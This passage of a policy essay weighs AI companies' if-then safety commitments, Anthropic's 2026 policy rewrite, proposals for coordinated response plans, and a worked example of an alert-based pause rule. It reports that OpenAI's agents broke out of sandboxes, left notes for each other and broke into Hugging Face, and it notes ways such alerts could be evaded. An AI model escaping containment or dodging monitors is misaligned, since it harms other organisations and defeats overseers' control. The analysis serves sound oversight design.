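People can also game an indicator once something depends on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. A bank can delay recording a loss to keep its capital ratio above a threshold. An AI company can train a model on questions like those in a safety test, or stop running a test that its next model might fail. Choosing a threshold is hard because late indicators, such as actual losses, are often the hardest to fake, while early ones, such as test scores, are easier to manipulate and raise more false alarms.

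### Companies' if-then commitments

AI companies have adopted their own version of the automatic measure. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. By December 2025 twelve companies had one. But Zhang and colleagues note that eight of the 20 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a policy had not done so.

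Anthropic's policy tied levels of safeguards to levels of capability. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that a new model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the next level of safeguards as a precaution. These included programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, and better protection of the model's weights against theft.

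Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the policy's latest version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many teams with other priorities had to cooperate to make the screening work, and that they would not have achieved as much without the policy. He works for the company, so he is not neutral, but he is also quite critical of other parts of the old policy. A commitment made in advance seems to have worked when the safeguards were difficult but achievable.

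### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but withdrew or weakened several promises about future models:

- The old policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new one does not.
- Protecting models against theft by most state-backed hackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise by Anthropic.
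- The company had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. It dropped that line and kept only a higher one, at which a model could double the pace of AI progress.
- It no longer describes the safeguards it would need two levels ahead.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, it found the lines much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are released before the results are ready.

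Anthropic also says that governments have moved slowly and that no single company can meet the strictest standards. It cites a RAND report's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

Karnofsky also argues that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop for years, which gave staff a strong reason to conclude that it had not. This is a serious flaw in any system where the organisation that takes the measurement also bears the consequences of the result. The Post Office had a similar reason not to look for faults in Horizon.

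Anthropic addressed this incentive by reducing the penalty for crossing the line. It could also have asked someone else to decide whether a model had crossed it, as bank supervisors do for banks. The new policy moves a little in this direction by requiring outside review of risk reports, but only for extremely capable models and only if the public version leaves out important information.

The timing gives critics some support. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not crossed the junior-researcher line, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the line. Its explanation may be sincere, since a line that nobody can measure is not much use. The company also voluntarily published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. Still, a promise provides little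 protection if the company that made it can withdraw it just as it begins to apply.

One reader of Karnofsky's post wrote that a promise you can change at any time is not a commitment. In another comment, a reader recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without crossing a clear line.

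Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. They therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also value its new promise to publish risk reports every three to six months, including on some unreleased models. They mainly worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

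Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly leads the field, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest.

The February version of Anthropic's policy also removed the old references to hacking, which had never been a formal category with its own threshold. In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. That the company acted without a threshold supports its case for flexibility, but it also shows how easily a list of thresholds written in advance can leave out the next danger.

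### Plans that involve more than one company

A company's policy guides its own staff but gives little guidance on how other companies, cloud providers and governments should respond. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect what happens if prevention fails. The paper cites experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. When players do not know how much is enough, they invest too little, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether its models had crossed a threshold, which creates much the same uncertainty for AI companies.

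Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company but does not improve itself further. Companies and agencies would then each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and run drills to test them.

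Such a plan might have saved time in July by giving OpenAI and Hugging Face an agreed contact and a rule for comparing records. OpenAI needed three days after first contacting Hugging Face to trace the break-in to its own agents.

The registry shares a weakness with Anthropic's policy, which is that a company might not follow its own plan. Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond and lose it if they fail to act. The bond would have to be large. If a pause would cost a company $50 million, it would save $40 million by breaking its promise and losing a $10 million bond. Companies are unlikely to volunteer for bonds big enough to prevent this because, as Mengesha recognises, they value their freedom to decide later.

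Mehta borrows more directly from financial supervision and focuses on models that companies use internally. Testers, researchers and companies would send reports to a government coordinator, who would judge how urgent each one was and pass it to a standing group of specialists. That group would already have a plan for the type of problem, such as cutting a model off from the network. This addresses a recurring failure in the histories of ignored warnings, where nobody had the job of acting on a known problem.

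The second half of Mehta's proposal requires stronger safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous. One of its three measures multiplies the computing power used to train the model by two scores from 0 to 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many systems it can reach:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Because the three numbers are multiplied, an isolated model scores close to zero however capable it is. That score would have been misleading in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of the sandboxes that kept their official reach small. Mehta partly anticipates this problem by setting a minimum reach score for very capable models, but that minimum would have to be fairly high to reflect what has happened since.

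Another measure counts hours of safety testing, giving more weight to independent testers and those with better access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with only public access. A company could game this measure by paying for many hours of similar tests, so Mehta would discount repeated work. The safeguards would normally adjust gradually as the measures changed, but one alarming test result could tighten them at once. This combination avoids the worst feature of the bank rule, under which a bank could look healthy until it was almost too late.

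Mehta's paper proposes a design that nobody has yet tried, and Mehta may be too confident about the bank regulation it is modeled on. Mehta writes that the reforms after 2008 addressed the gaps in that regulation, but Silicon Valley Bank failed under them.

China already has more of the legal structure that these proposals need. A national emergency plan issued in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Companies must pass a safety assessment and then register any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Zhang and colleagues propose that before regulators approve a frontier AI company's model, they should also require the company to have an if-then policy and to test for catastrophic risks. They cite Anthropic's revision as a reason to put such commitments into law.

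A Chinese regulator could withhold approval, which is an advantage over the American state laws because a bad test result would reach someone with the power to act on it. Chinese officials have also shown they can move fast. Early in 2026, they restricted the use of an AI agent called OpenClaw in state-owned firms and government agencies soon after it spread quickly through companies and local governments.

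However, China's current rules mostly concern the content that AI services show the public, and a model that a company uses only internally would not need approval. Chinese companies have also published little about their models' dangers. In one survey, only three of 13 developers had released any results from risk tests. Zhang and colleagues accept that companies that audit themselves may underreport problems.

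### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to prevent another intrusion like the one in July. It could adopt the following rule:

- **Indicator:** alerts that an AI agent has connected to a computer its task does not allow it to use
- **Line:** one alert
- **Duty:** the company's head of security must pause that type of test for two days, find out why the agent did it and tell a regulator within 72 hours

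This rule would probably have caught the agents at OpenAI on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began. That is weak evidence for the rule because it relies on hindsight. OpenAI's claims about its own new rules rely on hindsight too.

False alerts could trigger pauses far too often. If a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a month and its monitoring system raises a false alert on one in 10,000, it will have 30 false alerts over three months. If there is also one real case, only about 3% of the alerts are real, and two-day pauses for all 31 could take up as many as 62 of the 90 days. The earlier calculation for OpenAI suggested that a two-day pause was worthwhile if it removed at least a 7% chance of an incident like July's, so the company would be right to object to pausing at 3%.

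A 30-minute check of each alert would help. If staff can dismiss nine out of ten false alerts without dismissing any real ones, four alerts remain and one of them is real. The company would pause for eight days in total, and each pause would have a 25% chance of being justified. But if only a quarter of real cases would have grown into a serious incident, each pause has about a 6% chance of preventing one, slightly below the threshold. Including the harm to other companies would lower the threshold and could easily make pausing worthwhile again.

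The same trigger could also miss dangerous behavior. The agents at OpenAI left notes for one another on an internal service, which would not count as connecting to a forbidden computer. An agent could do serious damage without leaving the company's network, for example by altering the code that trains the next model. The company could also avoid alerts without making anything safer, by adding computers to the list an agent may use.

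Even a correct alert may come late. After OpenAI restarted its tests in July, the agents found a new way onto the internet by 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. A report sent at the end of a 72-hour deadline would have reached the regulator the day the break-in began. Only the pause could have prevented the break-in, so the duty to pause has to apply before anyone outside the company has read the report.

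Finally, the company might renegotiate the threshold. Imagine that it has an important release in two weeks and an alert has just stopped its tests. Managers could propose that the rule should cover only connections that cause harm, which sounds reasonable and would let testing restart. Such policies can change often. Anthropic issued four versions of its own in the 91 days from 24 February to 26 May 2026. Some changes were improvements, such as giving its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. In an earlier revision in May 2025, the same month it first applied its new security standard, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats the standard had to cover.

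A government could make late changes to the rule harder while still allowing them. It could require 90 days' notice of any change and apply the old rule to alerts that had already occurred. It could also require the company to publish how many past alerts the new wording would have excluded, so that outsiders could see whether the change clarified the rule or weakened it. A notice period would be a burden if the threshold turned out to be badly wrong, for instance if a software update produced 100 false alerts a month. The regulator would then need the power to suspend the rule quickly, giving its reasons in public.
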